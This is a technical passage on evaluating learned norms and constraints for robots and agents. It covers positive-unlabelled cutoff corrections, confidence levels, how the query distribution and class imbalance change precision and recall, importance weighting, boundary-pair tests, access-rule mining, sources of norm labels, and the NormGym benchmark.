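They train a network to tell demonstrated states from the policy's states. Its output g(s) estimates the probability that a state s in the combined data is labelled, which is lower than the probability that it is permitted. The correction depends on the label frequency f, the share of all permitted states in the combined data that have a label:

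1. Forbidden states never have a label, so the probability that s is labelled equals the probability that s is permitted times the probability that it is labelled if permitted.
2. Assume that this last probability is the same for every permitted state. It must then equal f.
3. It follows that g(s) = f × Pr(permitted | s), or Pr(permitted | s) = g(s) / f.
4. A state is more likely permitted than forbidden when g(s) / f > 0.5, which means g(s) > 0.5f.

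The cutoff therefore moves from 0.5 to 0.5f. If f is 0.4, a state that is certainly permitted has an output of only 0.4, so a cutoff of 0.5 would forbid every state. The corrected cutoff of 0.2 would permit that state. The same correction applies when one kind of error is worse than the other. If missing a prohibition is nine times worse than forbidding a permitted state, the robot should forbid any state whose chance of being permitted is below 90%, which means any output below 0.9f, or 0.36.

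If a norm clearly permits or forbids each state, a perfect network would output f for every permitted state and 0 for every forbidden one. Any cutoff between 0 and f would work, and 0.5f leaves equal room for error on each side.

The value of f is unknown. Peng and Billard mention estimating it as the network's highest output on any demonstrated state, since a certainly permitted state should have an output of f. This is fragile, because a single unusual state with an output of 0.9 would put the cutoff at 0.45 and forbid the typical permitted state at 0.4. In their experiments they instead tuned f by hand, setting it to 0.4 for a robot circling between two walls, 0.4 for a robot going round an irregular obstacle, and 0.6 for a four-legged robot kept away from a wall. The resulting cutoffs were 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. The baseline, an earlier method, kept a cutoff of 0.5. Peng and Billard's method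 had a higher IoU on the first two tasks and about the same on the third, but some of the advantage may have come from tuning the cutoff only for their method.

Step 2 is the random-labelling assumption, also called "selected completely at random". It requires the demonstrator and the policy to visit permitted states in similar proportions. The two-wall task suits it well because both follow the same circle wherever the walls allow. The assumption fails when breaking the norm takes the policy through permitted places that the demonstrator has no reason to visit. In the care home, a robot that cuts through the lounge also crosses the hallway outside it. Staff with trays rarely use that hallway, so perhaps only 2% of its visits in the combined data come from demonstrations. The network's output there is then 0.02, so a cutoff of 0.2 wrongly forbids the hallway.

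The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) describes the general case, in which each example of the labelled class has its own probability of receiving a label, called its propensity score. The right cutoff for a state would be half its propensity score, or 0.01 for the hallway, but to set it a learner would have to know how likely people were to demonstrate each permitted state. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, argue that most positive-unlabelled data is biased in this way, for example because people label the easy or obvious cases. They found that allowing for a possible bias improved classifiers even when its form was unknown.

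Removing labelled examples from a data set also changes the class proportions in what remains, which *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) calls internal label shift. If demonstrations labelled 40% of the care home's 950 permitted pairs, 570 permitted and 50 forbidden pairs would remain unlabelled. Forbidden pairs would make up 8.1% of the unlabelled pairs, compared with 5% of all pairs, so probabilities of being forbidden that were calibrated on the unlabelled pairs would be too high for the full set.

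In a follow-up, *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024), Peng and Billard call the random-labelling assumption potentially unrealistic and drop it. They treat the policy's states as reliably forbidden if they are further than a chosen distance from the nearest demonstrated states, then train an ordinary classifier on those states and the demonstrations, with a cutoff of 0.5. They now have to choose this distance instead of f. At a distance of zero, almost every state that nobody demonstrated counts as forbidden. They set it to 0.12 in a two-dimensional reaching task and 0.03 in a three-dimensional one. For an 18-dimensional running robot they chose 2.6, guessing that about 80% of the policy's states were forbidden. They acknowledge that performance can depend strongly on the distance.

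In the three-dimensional task, one version of the method had a recall of 94.2% and a precision of 47.6%, so more than half of what it forbade was actually permitted. A larger distance would probably have raised precision and lowered recall. A precision-recall curve over different distances would show whether the method could achieve high precision and high recall at the same distance.

### Letting the user set a confidence level

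A single output such as 0.8 doesn't show how many demonstrations it is based on, and a few demonstrations are weaker evidence than many. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets the user specify a confidence level λ, such as 90%. The method is meant to learn a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

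They illustrate the idea with a lane change on a motorway. Let φ be the fraction of people who would judge a trajectory safe. Because φ is unknown, the learner represents its uncertainty with a beta distribution, a standard choice for proportions. A network compares the trajectory with each demonstration and outputs two fractional counts, one for permitted and one for forbidden. The totals of these counts across demonstrations determine the distribution. The method then uses a cautious estimate of φ, the value that the true φ exceeds with probability λ.

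Suppose the counts are 2 for permitted and 0 for forbidden. The distribution gives a cautious estimate of (1 − λ)^(1/3), which is 0.79 at a confidence level of 50% and 0.46 at 90%. With a cutoff of 0.5, only the first user's robot may change lanes. If the permitted count rises to 8, the estimate at 90% becomes 0.1^(1/9), or 0.77, so the second user's robot may change lanes too. More demonstrations can therefore relax the norm at the same confidence level.

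In a simulated walking task with 150 demonstrations, Subramanian and colleagues tried confidence levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Agents trained at higher levels broke the true norm less often and earned less reward. At 70%, the violation rate during training fell below 30% in four of five simulated robot tasks. The exception was a pendulum task in which every method struggled. They take this as confirmation that the confidence level holds, but the violation rate depends on where the agent goes as well as on the learned norm. A direct test would be to learn the norm many times from fresh demonstrations and count how often the learned norm forbids everything the true norm does. This would test only for missed prohibitions, because a norm that forbids everything meets any confidence level.

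They also checked calibration on 500 trajectories, half of them permitted. They sorted them into five groups by predicted probability and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The average gap was smaller than an earlier method's in four tasks and similar in the pendulum task. Good calibration on such a test set doesn't carry over to settings where forbidden trajectories are rare. If half the test cases are forbidden, a trajectory with a calibrated score of 0.5 is as typical of forbidden behaviour as of permitted. Where only 5% of trajectories are forbidden, the same trajectory has a 5% chance of being forbidden.

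### Choosing and comparing cutoffs

A tester should choose the cutoff on one set of queries and score the norm on another, because a cutoff chosen on the scored queries can inflate accuracy by chance. Suppose a norm assigns random scores to ten pairs, four of them forbidden. If the tester tries every cutoff and keeps the best, accuracy on those ten pairs will average 68%. On new pairs with the same share of prohibitions, no cutoff for this norm can be expected to beat 60%, the accuracy of forbidding nothing. The same caution applies to thresholds used during learning, such as Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule or the distance in Peng and Billard's second method.

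Labelled examples of forbidden actions may be too scarce to divide in two. A tester can still control false prohibitions by applying conformal prediction to held-out demonstrations, which contain only permitted pairs. With 99 held-out pairs, each from a different demonstration, the tester sets the cutoff at the 95th lowest score. A new pair of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of scoring above it. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a similar calculation to decide when a learner should ask an expert for help, but its held-out data are states from the learner's early attempts. The guarantee would hold if later states came from the same source, but the learner's policy changes as it improves. For a learned norm, the guarantee covers only the kinds of pairs that people demonstrate, and it gives no information about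 recall.

Methods should be compared at equivalent cutoffs, and the same number is not equivalent across methods. In their second paper, Peng and Billard used 0.5 for all four methods. One was a plain classifier trained with all of the policy's states labeled as forbidden. If the demonstrator and the policy visit a permitted state equally often, this classifier outputs 0.5, which is exactly the cutoff. Their earlier derivation implies that its cutoff should be lower, and in a re-run of a HalfCheetah experiment for the first paper, they had lowered a similar classifier's cutoff to 0.2.

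Zhang and colleagues used a cutoff by rank, which forbids 15% of maze positions under every method. This is fairer, but it limits the IoU a method can reach. If the true norm forbids 10% of positions, even a perfect ranking gets only 10/15, or 67%. An agent may also use a different cutoff. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with simulated walking robots, the agent treated any score above 0 as forbidden.

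Matching the methods on one type of error avoids that limit. The tester sets each method's cutoff to give, say, a 2% false positive rate on the first set of queries, then compares recall on the second. The tester can also compare a graded norm with a rule this way, which has no cutoff to adjust and so gives a single point instead of a curve. If a rule catches three of the four forbidden pairs in the opening example and makes no false prohibitions, its recall is 75% and its precision is 100%. The graded norm reaches the same recall at a cutoff of 0.6, where its precision is 75%, so the rule is better at that level of recall, but only the graded norm can catch all four pairs.

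## How the choice of test cases changes the score

The care-home robot's precision of 67% and recall of 80% come from putting each of the 1,000 possible state-action pairs to the learned norm once. A tester who chooses the queries differently will get different figures for the same norm. Let Q be the query distribution, so that Q(x) is the probability of drawing query x. Then, for a query x from Q,

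precision under Q = Pr(true norm forbids x | learned norm forbids x)

recall under Q = Pr(learned norm forbids x | true norm forbids x)

where the bar means "given that". To calculate precision, the tester adds up Q(x) over the correct prohibitions and divides by the sum of Q(x) over everything the learned norm forbids. Recall has the same numerator, but the tester divides by the sum over everything the true norm forbids. If every pair is equally likely, both formulas reduce to counting pairs.

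The robot's norm can get almost any score, depending on which queries are in Q. Precision and recall are both 100% if Q covers only the norm's 40 correct prohibitions, and both 0% if Q covers only its 30 errors. Mixtures give scores in between. Only a norm with no errors gets the same score for every choice of queries.

### One norm under four query distributions

Four testers might plausibly choose these queries:

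- The first draws uniformly from all 1,000 pairs.
- The second wants plenty of forbidden cases, so half of the test set is forbidden and half permitted, with uniform draws within each half.
- The third records an agent that looks for shortcuts. Of its visits, 2% are to prohibitions that the learned norm catches, 8% to prohibitions it misses, 1% to false prohibitions, and 89% to pairs that both norms permit.
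- The fourth uses held-out demonstrations, which played no part in the learning and contain nothing forbidden. Suppose the learned norm wrongly forbids 0.3% of their steps.

| Queries | Share truly forbidden | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy | Accuracy of a norm that permits everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5% | 67% | 80% | 2.1% | 97% | 95% |
| Half forbidden | 50% | 97% | 80% | 2.1% | 89% | 50% |
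| Shortcut-seeking agent | 10% | 67% | 20% | 1.1% | 91% | 90% |
| Held-out demonstrations | 0% | 0% | Undefined | 0.3% | 99.7% | 100% |

Recall falls to 20% with the shortcut-seeking agent because most of its visits to forbidden pairs are to the few that the learned norm permits. The agent has a reason to visit those pairs because it seeks reward. Precision happens to be the same as under uniform sampling, so reporting only precision would hide the difference. On the demonstrations, precision is 0% because every prohibition is a mistake, and the norm that permits everything has perfect accuracy.

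### How the share of forbidden queries affects precision

The first two testers got the same recall and false positive rate but very different precision. Let π be the share of queries that are truly forbidden, r the recall, and q the false positive rate.

1. A query is truly forbidden with probability π, and the learned norm forbids it with probability r. Correct prohibitions therefore make up a share πr of all queries.
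2. A query is truly permitted with probability 1 − π, and the learned norm forbids it with probability q. False prohibitions make up a share (1 − π)q.
3. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)q).

When 5% of queries are forbidden (π = 5%), precision is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.02), or 67%. At π = 50%, it is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.0105), or 97%, and at π = 1% it is 28%. In the ownership test by Tan and colleagues, 42% of the queries were forbidden, and at that share the care-home norm would have a precision of 96%. A difference in precision between papers can therefore come entirely from their test sets.

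The formula is easier to use with odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × r / q.

For the robot's norm, r / q is 38, so in the half-forbidden test the odds that a prohibition is correct are 38 to 1. When only 5% of queries are forbidden, the odds fall by a factor of 19, which makes them 2 to 1. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) recommends this kind of adjustment when a test set contains more positive cases than real use does. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) applies it at each level of recall, which lets a tester redraw the curve for a different share of positive cases.

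Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how much the choice of test cases matters for a detector of economic announcements. The detector reports an announcement when the price of futures on the S&P 500 share index moves sharply within two minutes. Official calendars show which reports are right. They ran the same detector on three sets of dates.

| Dates | Share with an announcement | Precision |
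|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month | 10.5% | 18.3% |

The formula predicts a precision of 17.7% on the third set, using a false positive rate of 36.1% derived from the detector's rule. Averaging the first two figures would give 95.5%, but that treats precision as a fixed property of the detector. The false positive rate is high even though the rule requires a move of more than ten standard deviations, because these are standard deviations of one-second moves. Random moves add up over two minutes, so ten one-second standard deviations are less than one standard deviation of a two-minute move.

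Huang and colleagues argue that tests in which nearly every case is positive provide almost no evidence about the false positive rate. The Federal Reserve meetings provided none, because every date had an announcement. The first Fridays included 36 without an announcement, and the detector reported one on 11 of these, a false positive rate of 31%. Together with the recall of 68% on the same Fridays, that rate was enough to predict a precision of 21% on the third set, but the precision of 91% gave no sign of this problem.

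A test in which half the cases are forbidden can miss a learned norm's false prohibitions too. Suppose the tester uses all 50 forbidden pairs in the care home and draws 50 of the 950 permitted ones at random. The table shows how many of the norm's 20 false prohibitions the draw might include.

| False prohibitions in the test | Probability | Precision in the test | Estimated precision if 5% of queries are forbidden |
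|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 38% | 98% | 68% |
| 2 | 20% | 95% | 51% |

One unlucky draw barely changes the precision in the test, but it changes the estimated precision in real use by 17 points or more. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) warns that such sampling errors are often large when positive cases are rare. The test set needs enough permitted queries to measure a low false positive rate, but it doesn't have to match the real proportions of permitted and forbidden queries, because the tester can correct for those.

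### Tests that contain almost nothing forbidden

Held-out demonstrations don't need to be labeled, but they measure only false prohibitions and underestimate how common those are. A learning method is trained on similar actions by staff and learns to permit them, so most of its false prohibitions will be actions that staff rarely take. That is why the example has a false positive rate of 0.3% on demonstrations and 2.1% on all permitted pairs.

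The same problem occurs in computer security. Many organisations log who asked for access to which resource and whether the system granted it, and an algorithm can infer access rules from the log. Cotrini, Weghorn and Basin (2018), in *Mining ABAC Rules from Sparse Logs*, studied logs that contain fewer than 10% of all possible requests. (ABAC stands for attribute-based access control, in which the rules depend on attributes such as a person's job.) In the real logs they used, the system had granted more than 95% of the requests, since people seldom ask for access they are not supposed to have.

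In *Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining*, Cotrini Jimenez (2019) gives the example of an imaginary organisation with 48 people and one resource. Of its 16 French staff, the 12 engineers, managers and secretaries have all asked for access and received it. The other four are technicians, who should not have access and have never asked for it. The usual test holds back part of the log of requests, infers rules from the rest and checks them against the held-back requests. A standard algorithm infers that all French staff and all engineers may have access. These rules are right about every held-back request, but they let in the four French technicians. The test can't detect these missed prohibitions because no French technician appears in the log.

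To fix this, Cotrini and colleagues test the rules on every possible request outside the training data. A grant counts as correct only if the held-back part of the log shows that the system granted that request. The rule for French staff is then penalised for admitting the technicians. They tried both tests on logs from Amazon and a university computer lab, and on invented organisations, using each test in turn to choose the settings of several algorithms. In 80% of cases, the rules chosen with the new test had an F1 score at least as high as those chosen with the usual one, and the improvement was usually 30% or more. ("Authorised" is the positive class here, so in their scores a missed prohibition lowers precision.)

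The comparison is somewhat circular, since the F1 score seems to count unlogged requests in the same way as the new test. Counting them this way also assumes that people should not have access they have never requested. In the example, the organisation wants its American secretaries to have access, but none of them has requested it, so a rule that correctly grants it loses marks. Cotrini Jimenez defends this by arguing that people wrongly refused access will complain, while wrongly granted access may go unnoticed. This is a sensible way to choose cautious rules, but it measures how well the log supports a rule, not whether the rule is right. A tester who knows the true norm can do better by labelling the unlogged requests correctly.

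Cotrini and colleagues also use the idea of unsupported access inside their learning algorithm, Rhapsody, which scores a rule by its worst sizeable subgroup. The log shows access for 75% of the people covered by the rule for French staff and 67% of those covered by the rule for engineers. The engineers' rule still scores higher, because its lowest figure for any subgroup is 50% (the Americans), compared with 0% for the French rule (the technicians). *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (Cotrini, Corinzia and colleagues, 2019) later presented a general method for building such algorithms, and Cotrini Jimenez reports that its version for this type of rule outperformed Rhapsody. A tester of learned norms can apply the subgroup idea by reporting the lowest recall in any room with a reasonable number of forbidden pairs.

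### Queries near the boundary

Two test sets with the same share of forbidden queries can still give different scores if one contains harder queries. *MLRegTest* (van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) measured this by training neural networks to classify strings by whether they belong to a formal language, which is a set of strings defined by an exact rule. A rule might ban a particular run of letters or require an even number of a's. This task is similar to learning which trajectories a norm permits, except that the networks saw labelled examples of strings both inside and outside the language.

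The benchmark contains 1,800 languages in 16 classes. Van der Poel and colleagues trained 21,600 networks of four types, each on between 1,000 and 100,000 strings of 20 to 29 symbols, half of which belonged to the language. They made four test sets for each language, again with half the strings in the language. Two sets contained random strings, one with the same lengths as the training strings and the other with 31 to 50 symbols. The other two, again one short and one long, contained pairs of strings in which only one belongs to the language and changing, adding or removing a single symbol turns one into the other. The table shows the average accuracy.

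| Length of test strings | Random strings | Boundary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 29 symbols | 94.4% | 78.1% |
| 31 to 50 symbols | 88.8% | 73.4% |

Testing on boundary pairs instead of random strings reduced accuracy by about 16 points, while using longer strings reduced it by only about 5. For short strings, the error rate rose from 5.6% on random strings to 21.9% on boundary pairs. Half the cases were positive in every test, so the share of positives does not explain these differences. Random strings also hid differences between the types of network. The best and worst types were 2.9 points apart on short random strings but 13.1 points apart on short boundary pairs. The networks were small, with at most about 1.1 million parameters, so their accuracy is a poor guide to what current systems could achieve. The size of the gap between random and boundary accuracy is still a good reason to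 distrust a high score on random cases.

One likely reason for the gap is that a random string often breaks a rule in several places. If a network detects each violation half the time, independently of the others, it rejects 87.5% of strings with three violations but only 50% of strings with one. A forbidden string from a boundary pair is a single edit away from being permitted, so it gives the network fewer chances to detect a violation.

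A tester can make similar pairs for the care-home robot by starting with a forbidden query and changing one fact at a time until the true norm permits it. For example, the robot may not change the channel while a resident is watching, but it may once the resident has left. The robot might have learned not to touch the television in the afternoon, when residents usually watch. That norm could score well on random queries, but it would give the same verdict on both queries in the pair. Counting a pair as correct only when both verdicts are right exposes this kind of error.

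Boundary pairs can't replace the other tests because they don't show how often a robot will err in normal use, where most queries may be easy. They also miss errors far from the boundary, such as when Yang and Sibai's learned constraint marked open floor as unsafe.

Uniform sampling has the opposite weakness when the forbidden region is large, because much of the score comes from the region's interior. Peng and Billard point out that direct comparisons of the learned and true sets treat all forbidden states alike, although those near the boundary generally matter more. They reported one such comparison, IoU on uniformly sampled states, but also reported how often a trained agent broke the true constraint.

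Uniform scores can be misleading. Suppose the forbidden region is a block of 10 by 10 squares, and the robot starts outside it and moves one square at a time. One learned norm forbids only the 36 squares along the block's edge, and another forbids only the 64 interior squares.

| Learned norm | Precision | Recall | IoU | Can the robot enter the region? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids the 36 edge squares | 100% | 36% | 36% | No |
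| Forbids the 64 inner squares | 100% | 64% | 64% | Yes |

The norm that keeps the robot out gets the lower score. Uniform recall also penalises a method for missing the inner squares of the forbidden region, although the robot could never reach them and Chou and colleagues proved that demonstrations may reveal only the outer shell of such a region.

Under uniform sampling, the score also depends on how finely the tester describes each situation. Suppose one of the care-home robot's ten missed prohibitions is changing the channel while residents are watching. If the tester records the hour for that action only, this pair becomes 24 pairs, one for each hour. The robot now misses 33 pairs instead of 10, and its recall falls from 80% to 40/73, or 55%, although the norms it learned are the same.

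### Reweighting queries from one distribution to another

A tester who has drawn queries from one distribution can sometimes estimate the score under another without labelling any new ones. The method is called importance weighting. If the queries came from Q and the tester wants the score under P, each query x gets the weight

w(x) = P(x) / Q(x).

Queries that are more common under P than under Q get more weight, and the others get less. The tester then calculates precision and recall as usual, but adds up weights instead of counting queries. The table uses the average weight in each group to convert the uniform test of the care-home robot into a test for the shortcut-seeking agent.

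| Group | Pairs | Share under uniform sampling | Share of the agent's visits | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prohibitions | 40 | 4% | 2% | 0.5 | 20 |
| Missed prohibitions | 10 | 1% | 8% | 8 | 80 |
| False prohibitions | 20 | 2% | 1% | 0.5 | 10 |
| Correct permissions | 930 | 93% | 89% | 0.96 | 890 |

Recall is 20 / (20 + 80), or 20%, and precision is 20 / (20 + 10), or 67%, as in the direct test. To calculate the weights, the tester needs to know how often the agent visits each pair, but doesn't need to know in advance which verdicts are wrong.

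Adjusting for the share of forbidden queries is a special case of this method that gives all forbidden queries one weight and all permitted queries another. For a change from 5% forbidden to 50%, the weights are 10 and about 0.53. This works only if the mix of queries within each class stays the same, and the shortcut-seeking agent changes that mix. A tester who used the uniform recall and false positive rate and adjusted only for the agent's 10% share of forbidden queries would predict a precision of 81% instead of 67% and a recall of 80% instead of 20%.

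Large weights make the estimate unreliable when the sample is small, because one or two heavily weighted queries determine the result. Suppose the tester labels only 100 of the 1,000 pairs, chosen at random. On average, the sample contains four correct prohibitions and one missed prohibition, which gives the true recall of 20%. But the sample has a 35% chance of containing none of the ten missed prohibitions, and the estimated recall is then 100%. With four correct prohibitions and two missed ones, the estimate is 11%.

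If Q never draws a query that occurs under P, reweighting fails because there is no result to reweight. None of the queries in held-out demonstrations is forbidden, so no weighting of them can estimate recall. Likewise, an access log that contains no French technicians can't show how a rule treats them, however the log is weighted. The uniform grid that Zhang and colleagues used for their mazes has a similar gap. The agent in those mazes has momentum, but the grid contains only states in which the agent is at rest, so it can't show how the learned constraint classifies a moving agent.

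The calculation still produces a score when the test cases miss some of the agent's visits, and that score can be misleading. Suppose the held-out demonstrations include pairs that account for 60% of the shortcut-seeking agent's visits, and the learned norm is right on 99% of these after weighting. The weighted accuracy is 99%, but it leaves out the other 40% of visits. The true accuracy could be anywhere from 59%, if the norm is wrong on all of those, to 99.4%, if it is right on all of them. A tester can detect the gap by averaging the weights over a large sample from Q. The average would be close to 1 if Q covered all the visits, but here it would be about 0.6, the share that Q covers. This check requires actual probabilities for both distributions, so it fails if the tester has rescaled the weights to average 1.

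A better solution is to plan for both distributions before collecting the queries, by drawing half from uniform sampling and half from the agent's recorded visits. Every query that occurs under either distribution can then appear in the test. No query's weight can exceed 2, whichever distribution the tester wants a score for, because the mixture gives each query at least half of its probability under either one. Someone still has to decide the true answer for every query, including those about actions that nobody took.

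### Reporting several distributions side by side

The query distribution can change which of two norms scores higher. Under uniform sampling, the care home's cautious norm, which forbids 120 pairs, has an F1 score of 58%, and the robot's own norm has 73%. When half the queries are forbidden, the cautious norm scores 95% and the robot's norm 88%. The ranking switches when about 18% of the queries are forbidden. Two papers that tested these norms with different shares of forbidden queries could therefore reach opposite conclusions, even if neither made a mistake.

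*Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting precision on a balanced test set, on a fixed test set with the proportions expected in use, and on real images after deployment. The paper's classifier searches satellite radar images for signs of internal waves, which travel below the surface of the sea, and experts check what it finds. Only about one image in twenty contains one of these waves.

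| Classifier | Balanced test | Test with 5% positive | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 79.4% | Not reported | 19.2% |
| New | 99.6% | 92.7% | 79.4% |

The earlier classifier's balanced figure did not show that four out of five detections would be wrong. The new classifier's three figures help explain why its precision fell. A precision of 99.6% on a balanced test corresponds to odds of 249 to 1. Dividing by 19 gives about 13 to 1, or a precision of 92.9%, so the change in proportions accounts for all of the first drop.

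The second drop, to 79.4%, must have another cause, because the classifier was worse at telling positive images from negative ones after deployment. The area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the share of positive images, fell from 0.993 to 0.933, and recall was 66.9%, below the 80% minimum that Pinelo and colleagues had set. The fixed test set may have been too easy, because it included images of places that also appeared in the training data. A tester of learned norms could make the same mistake by testing a robot on new recordings from the rooms where it learned.

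A report on the care-home robot could likewise give the norm's recall and false positive rate under uniform sampling, its accuracy on boundary pairs, and its precision and recall on the recorded visits of an agent like the one that will use it. The report should give the number of forbidden and permitted queries beside each figure, so that readers can recalculate precision for other proportions and judge how uncertain it is. For comparisons between papers, *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) suggests recalculating precision as if every test set had the same reference share of positive cases. This adjusts for differences in proportions but not in difficulty, so a method tested on random queries would still have an advantage over one tested on boundary pairs.

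## Counterfactual queries and new environments

Suppose care-home staff carrying trays always leave the kitchen by the left-hand door and walk round the lounge rather than through it. The true norm forbids trays in the lounge, but the choice of door is only a habit. One robot learns the norm, while another learns the habit and forbids anything it has not seen staff do.

| Action with a tray | Do staff do it? | True norm | Robot that learned the norm | Robot that learned the habit |
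|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave by the left-hand door | Yes | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Leave by the right-hand door | No | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| Walk through the lounge | No | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |

The robots give the same answers about everything in the recordings, so no test on recorded behaviour can tell them apart. They also give the same answers about the lounge. A tester can tell them apart only by asking about the right-hand door. This is a counterfactual query, meaning one about an action that nobody took in the recordings.

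The same thing can happen with a whole test set. Suppose the recordings cover 600 of the care home's 950 permitted pairs, and a robot forbids every pair they don't cover. It forbids 400 pairs, 50 of them correctly, so its recall is 100% and its precision is 12.5%. A tester who took the permitted queries from the recordings and the forbidden ones from the true norm would find no errors, because the robot's 350 false prohibitions are all of permitted actions that don't appear in the recordings.

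Learning a habit is sometimes correct. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* suggests that some norms, such as practices and rituals, are perhaps best represented as habits. For example, if staff must lay the table in a fixed order, that order is the norm. But the recordings don't show whether an order is compulsory, so the tester needs another source for the true answers.

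### Where the true answers come from

A simulator that contains the norm as code can label any action, including one nobody has tried. Its labels are wrong only where the code differs from the norm people had in mind. One norm in NormGym, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, allows at most one agent in a marked zone. The formal condition checks whether anyone else is in the zone before the move. Read literally, it lets two agents step into an empty zone at once. A learner that had learned the rule as worded, and refused to enter alongside another agent, would then be scored as forbidding a permitted action.

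A model of how actions change the environment can supply some labels even if nobody can write the norm down. Zhang and colleagues apply their lemma about forgone reward by generating action sequences with a learned model and selecting those that seem to earn more than the expert did. In each of five environments, at least 92.2% of the selected sequences broke the norm. Like the lemma, this method doesn't show which step is forbidden, and it provides no queries labeled as permitted.

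Often people's judgements are the only authority on what a norm permits. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that norms about how close to stand to someone need not be written down anywhere. But people tend to infer that common behaviour is compulsory. In *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms*, Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026) showed 32 people animations of cartoon characters, some of whom moved in straight lines. The more characters moved that way, the more likely viewers thought it was that the group had a norm. In a second experiment, where some characters moved differently, viewers put the probability above 50% when three quarters conformed and below 50% when one quarter did. Conformity is reasonable evidence of a norm, but a group can also move in straight lines out of habit.

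Children make a similar inference. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* describes research in which children aged 4 to 13 heard that a group commonly listened to one kind of music. They disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, and explained that this was not allowed. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours in 10 situations. The correlation between how common and how appropriate people thought a behaviour was came to 0.84. Some of that must come from norms making forbidden behaviour rare, so we can't tell from the correlation how many of the judgements confuse commonness with appropriateness.

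Such confusion is a particular problem for a tester because the labellers may make the same mistakes as the robot. Suppose 15 of the care-home robot's 20 false prohibitions are harmless but unusual actions, and the labellers call these forbidden too. If the labellers make no other mistakes, the robot's precision appears to rise from 67% to 92% and its recall from 80% to 85%.

One remedy is to ask labellers for their reasons. Eriksson and colleagues asked some participants what the main problem would be for someone who disapproved of a behaviour, with "vulgar", "inconsiderate" and "lacks sense" among the options. Reading a newspaper at the cinema was a typical case of lacking sense. A tester could take that answer as a sign that an action may be odd rather than forbidden. Labels also go out of date. In the roughly twenty years since an earlier survey, ratings of crying had become more favourable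 in all 22 societies compared, while ratings of flirting had become less favourable in most of them.

Observed sanctions are closer to the norm than opinions are, because they show what a community acts on. But they exist only for actions that somebody took, and a bystander sees only some of them. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) collected 1,507 reports of responses to norm violations from 257 people. People were more likely to confront the offender if they were the victim or had more power, and more likely to gossip if the violation was severe or they had less power. Gossip and exclusion avoid direct contact with the violator (*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*), so a robot at the scene may see no reaction to some of the worst violations. The usual reaction also varies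 by country. According to *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, people rate gossip as more appropriate in countries where they rate physical confrontation and ostracism as less appropriate.

Missing sanctions lower measured precision. Suppose someone tries each of the care home's 1,000 pairs once, staff openly object to a random 60% of the forbidden ones, and the tester labels everything else permitted. Then 30 pairs are labeled forbidden, and the robot's norm classifies 24 of them correctly. Its measured recall is still 80%, but its measured precision falls from 67% to 40%.

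### How NormGym works

NormGym combines a simulator with sanctions. Each norm has a permissibility function w(s, a, s′), where s is the current state, a is the list of all the agents' actions, and s′ is the next state. The function equals 1 if a move is permissible and 0 if it is not. The sanction is 1 − w, so every violation is sanctioned, and the offender carries a red cross for one step.

Li and colleagues wrote 50 norms and made them arbitrary, so that a language model could not simply recall a familiar convention from its training. The norms belong to four families:

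- Access norms (12) depend only on where an agent goes, such as a ban on leaving by the bottom door.
- Procedure norms (11) govern how or when an agent moves, such as only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination norms (16) prescribe the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag.
- Allocation norms (11) divide up shared resources, for example by giving each of three social groups its own exit.

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in a café with scripted agents. Most of them obey the norm, but at least one ignores it so that the newcomer can observe violations. At every step the newcomer chooses an action and records its current belief about the norm. Its last belief is then frozen and used in 300 test episodes. Each norm has three episodes in the café, with new starting positions and goals, and three in a layout the newcomer has not seen, such as a bank or a library.

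Li and colleagues built each test episode so that the shortest path to the goals breaks the norm. For instance, if the norm forbids the bottom door, the newcomer's seat is next to that door. A planner that ignored the norm finished every task and broke the norm every time. An agent therefore can't pass just because its route never came near anything forbidden.

The main score, joint success, is the share of episodes in which the newcomer reaches both goals without a violation. Finishing matters because an agent that stands still breaks no norm. One neural network, trained by trial and error with a heavy penalty for violations, waited on 55% of its steps. The table gives joint success for the three strongest language models, and for GPT-5.6 Sol when the researchers told it the norm. The family columns give results for the café.

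| Model | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All, café | All, unseen layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0.0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 88.7% |

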